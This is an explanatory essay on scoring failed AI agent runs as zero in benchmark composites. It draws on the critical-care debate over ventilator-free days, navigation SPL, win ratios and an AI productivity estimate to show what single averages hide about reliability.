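# Scoring failed AI agent runs as zero, and what such scores show about reliability

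## How ventilator-free days work and how agent scores resemble them

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps. It can open files, run commands and act on the output. Researchers use benchmarks to compare agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and it fails if the result is wrong, missing or late.

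Many benchmarks record only whether each run succeeded. Some also measure how much time, cost or work a completed run saved compared with a stated baseline, such as a person doing the task unaided. These benchmarks need a score for failed runs too, and the simplest choice is zero. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, gives zero to failed runs by coding agents that speed up scientific software. The average over all runs, counting the savings from completed runs and zero for failed ones, is a zero-scored composite.

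Intensive-care researchers have used an average of the same form as the agent scores for more than two decades. Their measure, ventilator-free days (VFD), credits patients with days off a breathing machine and gives zero to patients who die. Researchers have also debated it, which makes it a useful guide to how much a single average of this kind can show about reliability. Reliability means how dependably an agent performs, including whether it repeats its successes, signals likely failure and limits the harm when it fails.

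### Scoring three patients

The count covers a fixed period, usually the 28 days after a patient enters a trial. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials*, a paper on trial statistics, defines the score as 28 − x if ventilation stops on day x. A patient who dies on the ventilator or is still on it when the period ends scores 0.

In an example with three patients, the first comes off the ventilator on day 8, stays off and is alive on day 28, which gives 28 − 8 = 20 ventilator-free days. The second is still on the ventilator on day 28 and scores 0. The third dies and also scores 0, whether the death is on day 2 or day 27. The average for the three is 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7 days.

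Suppose a patient comes off the ventilator on day 10 and dies on day 20. A review of trials in children, *Relevant Outcomes in Pediatric Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Studies*, notes that this patient has 10 days "alive and free of mechanical ventilation" but scores 0 under a rule that gives every non-survivor zero. *Reappraisal of ventilator-free days in critical care research* (Yehya, Harhay and colleagues, 2019) favors scoring such patients zero. Trials also differ in how they count days for patients who go back on the ventilator. *Sample size estimation in clinical trials using ventilator-free days* (Renard Triché, Futier and colleagues, 2023) found that, of 26 trials, 35% started the count only after the breathing tube came out for the last time, 27% added up the separate periods off the ventilator, and the rest did not specify.

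The scores also depend on the length of the period, which the trial's designers choose. With a 60-day period instead of 28, the patient who came off the ventilator on day 8 would score 52 instead of 20, and the patient who died would still score 0. A longer period therefore puts more weight on survival when researchers compare averages, as Verghis, McDowell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Re-analysis of ventilator-free days (VFD) in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) studies*.

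### What was wrong with counting deaths, or days on the machine

VFD came out of research on acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid and pass too little oxygen into the blood. Verghis and colleagues date the general idea of "free days" to 1992, while Renard Triché and colleagues date VFD to 1994 and cite the report of an American-European conference on ARDS. Both dates probably refer to that conference, which met in Miami and Barcelona in 1992 and published its report in 1994. *Report of the American-European consensus conference on ARDS*, by Bernard, Artigas and colleagues (1994), neither names nor defines VFD. But the committee did voice the complaint behind the measure, calling mortality "problematic" as the only endpoint for every trial. It also wanted trials to record when patients came off the ventilator and when they died, the two facts that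 a VFD score needs.

The major trial reported in *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (Brower, Matthay and colleagues, 2000) tested whether smaller machine breaths would help patients with injured lungs. Its two primary outcomes were death before a patient went home breathing unaided and the number of days without ventilator use up to day 28. In *Statistical evaluation of ventilator-free days as an efficacy measure in clinical trials*, Schoenfeld and Bernard (2002) still called ventilator-free days a new endpoint and warned that using it while ignoring mortality could mislead.

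Deaths are a difficult outcome to study partly because care improved and fewer patients died, which left treatments less room to show an effect. Suppose a treatment prevents a quarter of deaths, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. By the standard sample-size formula, the trial needs about 350 patients in each group if 40% of untreated patients die, and about 900 if 20% die. *Beyond Mortality* (Spragg, Bernard and colleagues, 2010) described how two decades of falling mortality had kept increasing the number of patients that US government-sponsored trials needed.

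There was also a medical reason. Bernard and colleagues observed that deaths among these patients are only partly due to the lungs. A treatment could therefore treat the lungs successfully but barely change the death rate.

The obvious alternative, time on the ventilator, has a worse defect, because a patient who dies on day 3 counts the same as one who recovers on day 3. Imagine two groups of ten patients. In the first, everyone lives, and seven come off the ventilator on day 8 and the three sickest on day 20. In the second, seven also come off on day 8, but the three sickest die on day 3. Average ventilator time is 11.6 days in the first group and 6.5 in the second, so the group with three deaths appears to have done far better. If the patients who died are left out, the second group's average is 8 days, which is still shorter than 11.6 because the deaths have removed its sickest patients.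 By VFD, the first group does better, with an average of 16.4 days against 14 for the second.

In the trial of smaller breaths, which had 861 patients, the treatment lowered deaths from 39.8% to 31.0% and raised average days without the ventilator from 10 to 12. But survivors spent about as long on the ventilator in both groups, 8.9 days with smaller breaths and 8.6 with traditional ones, according to figures in *Challenges and limitations of using ventilator-free days as an outcome* (Bruhn, Kattan and Cavalcanti, 2024). Researchers who compared only survivors' time on the ventilator would therefore have missed the treatment's benefit.

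The same trial shows that VFD does not always add statistical power, since the difference in deaths and the difference in ventilator-free days had the same P value, 0.007. VFD adds power when a treatment both reduces deaths and shortens ventilation, because both effects raise the average. Bruhn and colleagues therefore think VFD is justified when deaths are too rare to serve as the main outcome and researchers have good reason to expect shorter ventilation among survivors, with no harm to survival. Verghis and colleagues counted 191 critical-care studies of COVID-19 on the ClinicalTrials.gov registry by July 2022, of which about 160 used VFD as an outcome.

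### The same arithmetic for agents

Suppose an agent makes N runs and completes C of them, and the completed runs save S minutes in total. The failed runs add nothing to the total but still count in the number of runs, so the average is S ÷ N. That fraction splits into two factors, (C ÷ N) × (S ÷ C), or in words:

composite = completion rate × mean saving per completed run

The composite score is the completion rate multiplied by the success-only average. The completion rate is the share of runs that end in an acceptable result, and the success-only average leaves out failed runs. The two factors can't be worked out from the composite alone, because many pairs of numbers have the same product.

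Average VFD splits the same way. In a trial of the cholesterol drug simvastatin for ARDS, which Verghis and colleagues re-analysed, about 65% of the 537 patients came off the ventilator and survived to day 28. Those patients averaged 18.2 ventilator-free days. Multiplying 65% by 18.2 gives about 12 days, the average for the whole trial.

An agent score can replace time saved with another kind of saving or with a measure of quality. *Towards Medical AutoResearch*, a benchmark from UC Santa Cruz and NVIDIA for agents that do medical research tasks, uses quality in its score for segmentation, the marking out of structures in medical images. The score multiplies the completion rate by a measure of how well the agent's outlines overlap the correct ones.

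In an invented example, every task takes a person 60 minutes. Agent A completes 90% of its runs and saves 24 minutes on each completed run. Agent B completes 60% of its runs but saves 36 minutes on each one it completes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion rate | 90% | 60% |
| Mean saving per completed run | 24 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Zero-scored composite | 21.6 minutes | 21.6 minutes |
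| Failed runs per 100 | 10 | 40 |

The agents tie on the composite score because 0.9 × 24 and 0.6 × 36 are both 21.6. A would rank higher on completion rate alone, and B on the average over successful runs alone. Over 100 tasks, each agent would save 2,160 minutes of work, but A would fail 10 tasks and B would fail 40. The composite score does not show this difference.

This score closely resembles the hospital measure, with 60 minutes in place of 28 days. A completed run that still takes t minutes scores 60 − t, just as a patient who leaves the ventilator on day x scores 28 − x. A's completed runs take 36 minutes and B's take 24, so they score 24 and 36 respectively. A failed run scores zero, as does a patient who dies. A correct result that takes the full 60 minutes saves no time, so it also scores zero, like a patient who is alive but still on the ventilator on day 28.

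Ventilator-free days and agent scores are similar only in structure. The comparison holds whether or not benchmark designers borrowed the rule from medicine, since multiplying a rate by an average is simple enough for people to arrive at independently. A failed run is also much less serious than a death, because the person who wanted the task done can usually take more time to try again or do it by hand.

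VFD was invented partly to avoid the distortion from leaving out patients who died, and that reason carries over to agents. An agent that fails on all the slow, difficult tasks will have an impressive success-only average, for the same reason that the group with three early deaths had such short ventilator times. The other reason, getting more statistical power from each patient, carries over less well. Trials needed a composite partly because patients are scarce and deaths had become rarer, but a benchmark's designers can often buy more runs.

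The biggest difference between the two settings is that an agent can attempt the same task repeatedly from the same starting point, while a patient goes through the 28 days only once. No trial can find out whether the same patient would have survived a second time. Repeated runs can show whether Agent B's 60% success rate means that it always completes the same six tasks in ten or that it has a 60% chance of completing each task. The composite is 21.6 minutes in both cases, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone relying on the agent.

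## The case for scoring a failed run as zero

The simplest argument for scoring a failed run as zero is that an average saving per task should count every task the agent was given. Suppose an office gives an agent 100 tasks and it fails 40. Staff then do those 40 by hand, in the time they would have spent anyway, so the agent has saved them nothing on those tasks. To find the average saving per task, the office should divide the total saving by 100, because dividing by the 60 completed tasks would overstate the benefit. The office doesn't have to judge how bad each failure was, since a zero means only that the run delivered nothing.

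Intensive-care researchers make a similar case for ventilator-free days. The measure counts deaths and adds statistical power, and *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* repeats another reason for using it, from Yehya and colleagues: less time on a ventilator is itself better for patients and costs less. Similarly, users want an agent to save them time.

### How leaving out failures flatters weak agents

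Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks that each take a person 60 minutes. Six are easy for agents and four are hard. Agent C completes all ten, taking 10 minutes on each easy task and 40 on each hard one. Agent D takes 15 minutes on each easy task and fails all the hard ones.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving on each of 6 easy tasks | 50 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Saving on each of 4 hard tasks | 20 minutes | none (fails) |
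| Total saving | 380 minutes | 270 minutes |
| Success-only average | 38 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Zero-scored composite | 38 minutes | 27 minutes |

D is worse than C at all ten tasks, yet it has the higher success-only average. C's average includes four hard tasks on which it saved only a little time. D failed those tasks, so its average leaves them out. C has the higher composite score, 38 minutes to D's 27.

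A success-only average also gives developers a bad incentive. C's developers could raise it from 38 minutes to 50 by making the agent give up on hard tasks, although users would lose 80 minutes of savings. The same change would lower the composite from 38 to 30. In general, turning a completed run into a failure lowers the composite if the run saved any time, but raises the success-only average if the run saved less than that average.

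Researchers could instead compare C and D only on the tasks that both completed, where C would win by 50 minutes to 45. That works for two agents, but if there are twenty, they may all complete only a few of the same tasks, and those will mostly be the easy ones.

### Ranking agents with one number and fewer runs

An agent that leads on both completion rate and saving per completed run ranks first without a composite score. When different agents lead on the two measures, ranking them requires a decision about how to weigh completion against savings. A composite that scores failed runs as zero sets that weighting in advance. Halving an agent's completion rate lowers its score as much as halving its saving per completed run. People may dislike this weighting, but it is easy to state and applies to every agent alike.

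The statistical argument for scoring a failed run as zero comes from medicine. *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation* calls greater power than a yes-or-no outcome "a key rationale" for using ventilator-free days. Suppose Agent E completes 60% of its runs and saves 24 minutes on each completed one, while Agent F completes 70% and saves 30 minutes. A researcher needs about 350 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in completion rates at the usual 5% significance level. With failed runs scored as zero, the agents save an average of 14.4 and 21 minutes per run. If savings on completed runs have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, about 80 runs of each agent are enough to detect that difference with the same probability.

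The advantage disappears if F is more dependable but no faster. If F also saved only 24 minutes per completed run, the researcher would need about 530 runs of each agent to detect the difference in composites. That is more than for completion rates alone, because the variation in savings adds noise but no further difference between the agents. As Schoenfeld and Bernard noted for VFD, the smaller samples depend on both components improving.

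### Could a treatment that kills more patients win?

A treatment that kills more patients might still score better on a composite of deaths and recovery times if it gets the survivors off the ventilator sooner. Schoenfeld and Bernard modeled ventilation time and mortality together and concluded that a treatment that raised mortality was unlikely to produce a statistically significant improvement in ventilator-free days.

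For example, suppose 30% of untreated patients die and the survivors average 18 ventilator-free days, which gives a group average of 0.7 × 18 = 12.6. If a treatment raises deaths to 35%, its survivors must average 19.4 days just to match that. In a trial with 400 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 7 days among survivors, they would have to average almost 22 days for the treatment to look significantly better, which means spending about 6 days on the ventilator instead of 10. Few treatments that harm some patients are likely to help the rest that much.

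Schoenfeld and Bernard thought such a result even less likely if researchers also required a nominal improvement in mortality, meaning fewer deaths in the treated group, even if the difference is too small to be statistically significant. With their warning against ignoring mortality, this defense supports using VFD as a trial's main outcome when researchers also track deaths, but it doesn't support publishing the composite alone.

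The defense is also weaker for agents, because it depends on how much treatments usually achieve, and agents can differ far more than two arms of a hospital trial. In the earlier example, Agent B failed four times as often as Agent A and still tied, because it saved 50% more time on each completed run. A gap that large between two agents would not be surprising, so a benchmark's designers can't assume that an agent with many more failures will get a lower composite score.

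### An early agent version: success weighted by path length

Researchers working on robots and simulated agents that find their way through buildings were using a zero for failure well before the current language-model agents. By 2018 their field had many incompatible tasks and scoring rules, and a working group met to agree on common ones. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, published the group's recommendations. They considered several aspects of performance, including how close an agent got to its goal and how long it took, but wanted "a single summary measure" as the main basis for comparing agents. They chose success weighted by path length, or SPL:

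SPL = (1 ÷ N) × the sum over all runs of S × ℓ ÷ max(p, ℓ)

N is the number of runs. In each run, S is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that succeeds after traveling 20 meters when the shortest path is 10 meters scores 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 for that run. A failed run scores 0 however far the agent traveled. Without the "max", a run could score above 1, because an agent may succeed by stopping slightly short of the goal.

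Anderson and colleagues illustrated the measure with three cases. An agent that succeeds in half its runs, always by the best route, scores 0.5 (0.5 × 1). An agent that always succeeds, but by a route twice as long as necessary, also scores 0.5 (1 × 0.5). An agent that succeeds in half its runs, by a route twice as long as necessary, scores 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). Each score is again the success rate multiplied by the saving, measured here as average path efficiency.

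They used the tie to illustrate the formula and did not argue that the two agents are equally useful. For fetching medicine, the slow robot that always arrives is probably the better choice. For delivering leaflets on a small battery, the choice is less clear.

The working group also defined success more strictly than some earlier research, which counted a run as successful as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal. Anderson and colleagues objected that an agent could "merely stumble upon the goal" without recognizing it. Under their rule, a run succeeds only if the agent gives a "DONE" signal while near enough to the goal, by default within twice its own body width. An agent that reaches the goal but moves on without giving the signal gets an SPL of zero, however good its route was.

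Unlike a score in minutes, SPL has the same maximum, 1, for every run. A perfect trip across a room counts as much as a perfect trip across a building, whereas long tasks can dominate an average of minutes saved. But short routes leave little room for error, as *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) pointed out. A 2-meter detour lowers the score to 0.67 on a 4-meter route but only to 0.95 on a 40-meter one, so SPL figures from datasets with very different path lengths aren't comparable. The paper also noted that SPL ignores the time an agent spends turning on the spot, a problem that *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) tried to fix by using time instead of distance.

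*ObjectNav Revisited* also criticized scoring failures as zero. Success is all or nothing, so an agent that stops just outside the permitted distance scores zero for the run, which gives average SPL high variance. That variance partly weakens the claim that composites need fewer runs. Still, the paper kept SPL as the measure for its task, pending a better one.

SPL is still widely used eight years after the working group proposed it. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) lists success rate and SPL as the standard measures for agents that search for objects. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls SPL a key metric because it "jointly evaluates success and efficiency", and also defines success rate as a separate measure. Although Anderson and colleagues wanted a single number, they encouraged researchers to report other measures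 beside SPL, including collisions, energy use and the agent's final distance from the goal.

### The same discount on real work

In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the same kind of discount to an estimate for the whole US economy. It had earlier estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over the next decade. That estimate was based on the time people appeared to save and made no allowance for failures. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, called this omission "a salient critique" and lowered the estimate to about 1.0 points.

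They used a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer service, and a million records from Anthropic's API, through which businesses connect Claude to their own software. All came from one week in November 2025. The calculation went as follows:

1. Appel and colleagues matched the conversations to work tasks in O*NET, a US database of what people in each occupation do. They kept the tasks that appeared at least 200 times.
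2. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person alone and how long it took with AI. The gain was the logarithm of the ratio between the two. If AI cuts a one-hour task to 10 minutes, the ratio is 6 and its natural logarithm is 1.79.
3. They multiplied each task's gain by the share of conversations on that task that succeeded. With a success rate of 67%, the gain of 1.79 falls to 1.20.
4. They added up the gains across the economy, giving each task a weight equal to its share of wages. Tasks without data counted as unchanged.
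5. They assumed that the total gain would arrive over ten years, along with the extra investment that higher productivity would bring.

Without the third step, both datasets gave an estimate of 1.8 points a year. With it, the estimate fell to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. Multiplying 1.8 by the average success rates, 67% for Claude.ai and 49% for the API, would give 1.2 and 0.9. The API estimate is slightly higher than that, probably because the tasks that contributed most to the total succeeded somewhat more often than the average API record.

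Multiplying a gain by a success rate is the same as counting the full gain for successful conversations and zero for failed ones, then taking the average. Averaging logarithms this way gives a larger speedup than averaging minutes. In the one-hour example, a logarithmic gain of 1.20 corresponds to working 3.3 times as fast, or about 18 minutes per task. If 67% of attempts take 10 minutes and the other 33% leave the person to spend the full hour, the average time is 26.5 minutes, or 2.3 times as fast.

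Appel and colleagues acknowledged that there are other ways to adjust for reliability. They justified theirs by treating a task as a set of smaller steps, with workers using AI only on the steps it does well. On that view, the success rate is the share of steps that AI can handle, and people do the rest at their usual speed. This reasonably describes someone drafting a report with a chatbot, but it is less convincing for an agent that takes on a whole job and returns a single result, which the user must either accept or throw away.

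The discount affects comparisons between tasks as well as the total. On Claude.ai, AI sped up tasks 9 times when the prompts took a high-school education to understand, and 12 times when they took a college education. The success rate fell from 70% on tasks below high-school level to 66% on college-level tasks. The largest apparent savings were therefore on the tasks that failed most often, the reverse of the example with Agents C and D. The more complex tasks still showed larger gains after the adjustment.

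#### How Claude judged success

The result's accuracy depends on the success rates, which Claude estimated from the transcripts. For Claude.ai, Appel and colleagues compared Claude's judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations where users had given feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They reported that a simple question about success matched the human ratings better than a complex one. They described their measures as "directionally accurate" and warned against treating any of them as exact.

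The two success rates also measure different things. A Claude.ai transcript can include several rounds of correction, so a conversation may still succeed after a poor first answer. The API data consisted of single requests and responses, with no link to what came before or after. Some of the gap between 67% and 49% may therefore reflect what Claude could see in each record and how much opportunity users had to correct mistakes.

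Scoring failures as zero corrects for tasks that Claude attempted and failed, but no score for failed runs can correct for tasks that users never tried because they expected failure. People choose which tasks to give Claude, and they tend to bring tasks they are "more confident will work", as Anthropic (2026) put it in a summary of the findings. If the tasks they leave out are harder, the observed success rate is too high for work in general, much as Agent D's average was too high when its failures were missing. A benchmark avoids this by giving every agent the same fixed tasks.

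#### What later reports changed

Claude still judged success in the next report, which covered February 2026. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow tasks, and 4 after also allowing for the model, type of use and country. Experience may make people better at using Claude, or those who got poor results may have stopped using it. Either way, a success rate from real use partly depends on who the users are, and so does any productivity estimate based on it.

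By June 2026 many sessions were long agent tasks, and Anthropic (2026) had rebuilt its data collection to handle them. The new system labels what each conversation produced. By its labels, 93% of chat conversations and sessions in Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, yielded some output, such as an explanation, a document or a piece of code. Wrong answers and broken programs also count as outputs, so this figure is not a success rate. In a survey in the same report, 86% of respondents said AI had made them faster and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work.

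Neither report updated the productivity estimate in its main findings, so the figures of 1.0 and 1.2 points still describe use in November 2025, mostly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They are now more useful for showing how much a discount for failure can matter than for forecasting.

### What the zero assumes

In all these calculations, a score of zero means the user is no better or worse off than without the agent. In the office with 100 tasks, the zeros are correct if staff learn of each failure immediately and can do the job by hand as if the agent had never tried. The productivity estimate relies on the same assumption in counting failed conversations as zero gain.

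A real failure can save less or more than zero time. If a person spends 10 minutes on a failed attempt and then does the one-hour task alone, the job takes 70 minutes, so the saving is minus 10. With a success rate of 67% and a saving of 50 minutes per success, counting those lost minutes lowers the average saving from 33.5 minutes to 30.2. The loss is larger if checking the result takes a long time, and can be much larger if the user acts on a wrong answer without noticing. But a failed run may also leave behind notes or half-finished code that make the job shorter.

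The case for zero therefore holds only if a failed run leaves the user no better or worse off than no run at all. Its supporters need to check this for each kind of task.

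## The case for reporting completion and savings separately

Even when a failed run leaves the user no better or worse off, so that the composite gives the correct average saving, two agents can have the same average but very different completion rates. Critics of composite scores therefore want benchmarks to publish the completion rate and the mean saving per completed run separately. A middle position keeps a single comparison but compares agents on completion first, and on time only when completion doesn't decide between them.

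### What a point of completion is worth

Agents A and B, from the earlier example, both score 21.6 minutes on tasks that take a person 60, and many other agents would get the same score. If p is the completion rate and s is the mean saving per completed run, an agent scores 21.6 whenever

p × s = 21.6, or s = 21.6 ÷ p

On a graph of s against p, this is a curve of equal scores. Some of its points are:

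| Completion rate | Mean saving per completed run | Failed runs per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 21.6 minutes | 0 |
| 90% (Agent A) | 24 minutes | 10 |
| 75% | 28.8 minutes | 25 |
| 60% (Agent B) | 36 minutes | 40 |
| 45% | 48 minutes | 55 |
| 36% | 60 minutes | 64 |

The curve stops at 36% completion because no run can save more than the full 60 minutes. An agent near that end of the curve fails almost two runs in three but gets the same score as an agent that never fails.

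Over 100 runs, B fails 30 more times than A, losing the 24 minutes A would have saved each time, or 720 minutes in all. On the 60 runs B completes, it saves 12 minutes more per run than A would, which is also 720 minutes.

How much the composite rewards completion depends on how fast the agent is. One more percentage point of completion means one more completed run in every 100, which raises the average by s ÷ 100. That is 0.24 minutes for A and 0.36 for B. An agent that saves 6 minutes per completed run gains 0.06 minutes from the extra point, while one that saves 54 minutes gains 0.54. An agent that always takes the full 60 minutes scores zero whether it completes 10% of its runs or all of them.

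This weighting is reasonable if minutes are all that matter, since a failure by a fast agent wastes a bigger potential saving. But if each failure means a missed deadline, it does the same damage however fast the agent's other runs are. Someone who knows both the completion rate and the savings can choose A for work with deadlines and B for work that staff can easily redo, but they couldn't make that choice from the figure of 21.6 minutes alone.

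### Equal scores in hospital trials

Clinical researchers have drawn the same kind of curve for ventilator-free days. *Ventilator-Free Day Outcomes Can Be Misleading* (Bodet-Contentin, Frasca and colleagues, 2018) showed that a median of 10 ventilator-free days can come from a group in which 10% of patients died and survivors spent a median of 14 days on the ventilator, or from one in which 40% died and survivors spent a median of 5 days on it.

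These figures are medians, whereas an agent composite is a mean, and a median obscures deaths differently. If 100 patients are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the median is the score in the middle. If 10 died, the middle patient is about the 40th slowest of 90 survivors to come off the ventilator, which is fairly typical. If 40 died, the middle patient is about the tenth slowest of 60 survivors, and most of the others recovered much sooner. If more than half died, the median is zero however well the rest did.

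Bodet-Contentin and colleagues concluded that ventilator-free days have "many drawbacks". They preferred to analyze the time until patients come off the ventilator, using methods such as Gray's test, which treats death as a competing event that prevents recovery. In their invented example, Gray's test distinguished groups with equal medians but very different ventilation times better than the usual tests did.

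#### The TEAM trial

Something similar happened in TEAM, a large trial of early exercise for patients on ventilators. Hodgson, Bailey and colleagues (2022), in *Early Active Mobilization during Mechanical Ventilation in the ICU*, randomly assigned 750 adults in 49 hospitals to usual care or to lighter sedation with daily physiotherapy. Both groups had a median of 21 ventilator-free days. The article described deaths by day 28 as "similar" and put the figures in a supplement. Serpa Neto and colleagues later re-analyzed the trial in *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation*, and reported that 16% of patients had died by day 28 with early exercise and 11% with usual care.

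Early exercise may not have caused the extra deaths. With about 370 patients in each group, a gap of five percentage points is on the border of statistical significance. By day 180 the gap had narrowed to three points (22.5% against 19.5%), which chance could easily explain. But more patients in the exercise group had adverse events that the exercise might have caused (9.2% against 4.1%). A reader who saw only the two medians of 21 would not know there was a question about safety.

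The means were slightly more informative, at 16.5 days with early exercise and 17.2 with usual care. Dividing each mean by the share of patients who survived gives about 19.6 days per survivor with early exercise and 19.3 with usual care. The extra deaths therefore lowered the exercise group's mean by about one day, and slightly faster recovery among survivors raised it by about a quarter of a day. Without the death rates, readers can't do this calculation, and a difference of 0.7 days looks too small to worry about.

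#### When a large gain looks small

Composites can also make an improvement look smaller. Serpa Neto and colleagues imagine a treatment that doesn't affect mortality but cuts the average time on the ventilator from 3 days to 2. Most clinicians would be impressed by a reduction of one third. Measured in ventilator-free days, however, the improvement is only about 4%, from 25 to 26. With 90 days of follow-up, it would be from 87 to 88. Serpa Neto and colleagues call this the "perception distortion effect". They suggest also reporting survivors' time on the ventilator, as long as deaths are no higher in the treated group.

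On a 60-minute task, an agent that takes 2 minutes saves 58, and one that takes 3 minutes saves 57. For a person who would otherwise do the task, the two are almost equally good, and their composite scores rightly differ very little. For a company that pays for every minute an agent runs, the faster one costs a third less, so the company would need to see running times as well as savings.

### Two kinds of zero

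A score of zero is ambiguous because patients who died and patients still on the ventilator on day 28 both get it. Verghis and colleagues counted the two groups in the simvastatin trial. Of its 537 patients, 132 had died by day 28 and 55 were still on the ventilator, so 187 scored zero. Half of the patients who scored above zero were clustered between 14 and 23 ventilator-free days. The average for all patients was 12 days, which fell between the zeros and this cluster, where there were the fewest patients.

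Verghis and colleagues tried several statistical models on these scores and found a hurdle model the most promising. One part of the model compares how many patients in each group clear the "hurdle" of scoring above zero, by surviving and coming off the ventilator. The other part compares the scores of only those patients who cleared it.

On simvastatin, 69.8% of patients had any ventilator-free days, against 61.0% on placebo, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.03). Among those patients, the average was 17.8 ventilator-free days on simvastatin and 18.7 on placebo (P = 0.09). These opposite differences partly canceled out in the composite. Its average differed by only 1.1 days between the two groups, which was not significant in a t test, the standard comparison of two averages (P = 0.20).

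In a trial of albuterol, an asthma drug, the hurdle model suggested harm. Only 67.8% of treated patients cleared the hurdle, compared with 78.5% on placebo (P = 0.03), while the t test gave P = 0.087. Two other trials showed no significant difference on either part of the model. These results are only suggestive, because the analyses were exploratory, none of the models fitted the scores well, and running two tests per trial makes a false positive more likely.

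A hurdle model separates zeros from other scores, but it still groups deaths with long ventilation. Verghis and colleagues also tried a zero-inflated model, which treats deaths as an extra source of zeros. Simple counts are clearer than either model. In the simvastatin trial, 22.1% of treated patients died, compared with 26.9% on placebo, and 8.1% were still on the ventilator at day 28, compared with 12.2% on placebo.

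Agent scores have the same ambiguity. If 30 of an agent's 100 runs score zero, all 30 may have failed, or 10 may have failed while 20 produced correct results too slowly to save time. An agent with 30 failures is much riskier to use than one with 10. Benchmark designers already check whether each result is acceptable, so they can distinguish these cases without a statistical model by publishing the number of failures.

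### Advice and practice in medicine

Yehya and colleagues accept ventilator-free days as an outcome but still recommend examining its components alongside any analysis of the composite. Their paper, *Reappraisal of ventilator-free days in critical care research*, sets out when and how to use the measure. Schoenfeld, who had studied the measure's statistical properties with Bernard in 2002, co-wrote the paper.

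Bruhn and colleagues give clinicians the same advice, partly because deaths and ventilation time can move in opposite directions. They cite a trial of steroids for persistent ARDS whose results suggested more deaths but less time on the ventilator.

Many trials don't follow this advice. *Reporting of Hospital-Free Days As an Outcome Measure in Critical Care Trials* (Shackleton, Vollam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies that used a related measure, the number of days patients spend alive and out of hospital. Of these, 69 did not report all the components, most often leaving out how long patients stayed in hospital. About half did not state what score they gave to patients who died. The review may overstate the problem, because 61 of the 110 were protocols or registry entries, and the finished articles may include more. Still, readers can't interpret an average of this kind without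 knowing how the researchers scored deaths.

Even when a benchmark publishes both components, the mean saving per completed run is not a fair comparison by itself, because it covers different tasks for different agents. This is the flaw that put Agent D ahead of Agent C. Hodgson and colleagues gave a similar warning about their quality-of-life results, which came only from survivors and so "do not represent randomized comparisons". A benchmark should therefore always print the completion rate next to the saving.

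### Comparing completion first and time second

The International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, ranks on two measures without multiplying them. Teams that solve more problems rank higher, and ties go to the team with the lower total time, including penalties for wrong submissions. A team that solves eight problems slowly therefore beats one that solves seven quickly. Under this rule, Agent A would beat Agent B no matter how fast B worked.

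The disadvantage is that a tiny lead in completion outweighs any difference in time saved. An agent that completes 901 of 1,000 runs and saves 5 minutes on each would beat one that completes 900 and saves 50 minutes on each. A contest has to produce a winner, but a benchmark does not, and a difference of one run in 1,000 on a benchmark is usually luck.

#### The win ratio

Heart researchers often use a related method, the win ratio, which compares individual patients instead of group totals. *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) gave an early short description of it. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual version, in which researchers compare every treated patient with every control patient. If one patient in a pair outlived the other, that patient wins. If deaths don't separate them, the researchers compare the next outcome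 on a fixed list, such as time until a hospital stay. They continue down the list until one patient wins, and if no outcome separates the two, the pair is a tie. The win ratio is the number of pairs that treated patients win divided by the number they lose.

For agents, completion would come first on the list and time saved second. Suppose Agent G makes three runs, saving 20 minutes on one and 28 on another and failing the third. Agent H also makes three runs, saving 40 minutes on one and failing the other two. That gives nine pairs:

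| | H saves 40 minutes | H fails | H fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **G saves 20 minutes** | H wins on time | G wins on completion | G wins on completion |
| **G saves 28 minutes** | H wins on time | G wins on completion | G wins on completion |
| **G fails** | H wins on completion | Tie | Tie |

G wins four pairs, loses three and ties two, so its win ratio against H is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33.

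The more dependable agent can still lose when completion is compared first. Suppose every completed run by A saves 24 minutes, every completed run by B saves 36, and failures are independent. A completes and B fails in 36% of pairs (0.9 × 0.4), while B completes and A fails in 6%. Both fail in 4%. Both complete in the remaining 54%, and B wins all of those because it saves more time. A therefore wins 36% of pairs and loses 60%, for a win ratio of 0.6. B ranks ahead on the win ratio, A ranks ahead under the contest rule, and they tie on the composite.

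The TEAM trial has the same pattern. In about three-quarters of its pairs, both patients were alive on day 28, so ventilation time decided most of the comparisons. The win ratio was 0.96 (P = 0.64), which does not show the five-point gap in deaths.

Researchers can reduce the influence of time by requiring a minimum margin for a win. In EMPULSE, a heart-failure trial, patients had to be at least 5 points better on a symptom questionnaire to win on that outcome. Other margins barely changed the P value, and Pocock and colleagues suspect that the choice usually matters little, but it matters a lot for A and B. If a 12-minute lead is too small to count, the 54% of pairs in which both agents complete the task become ties. A then wins 36% of pairs and B wins 6%, so A's win ratio rises from 0.6 to 6.

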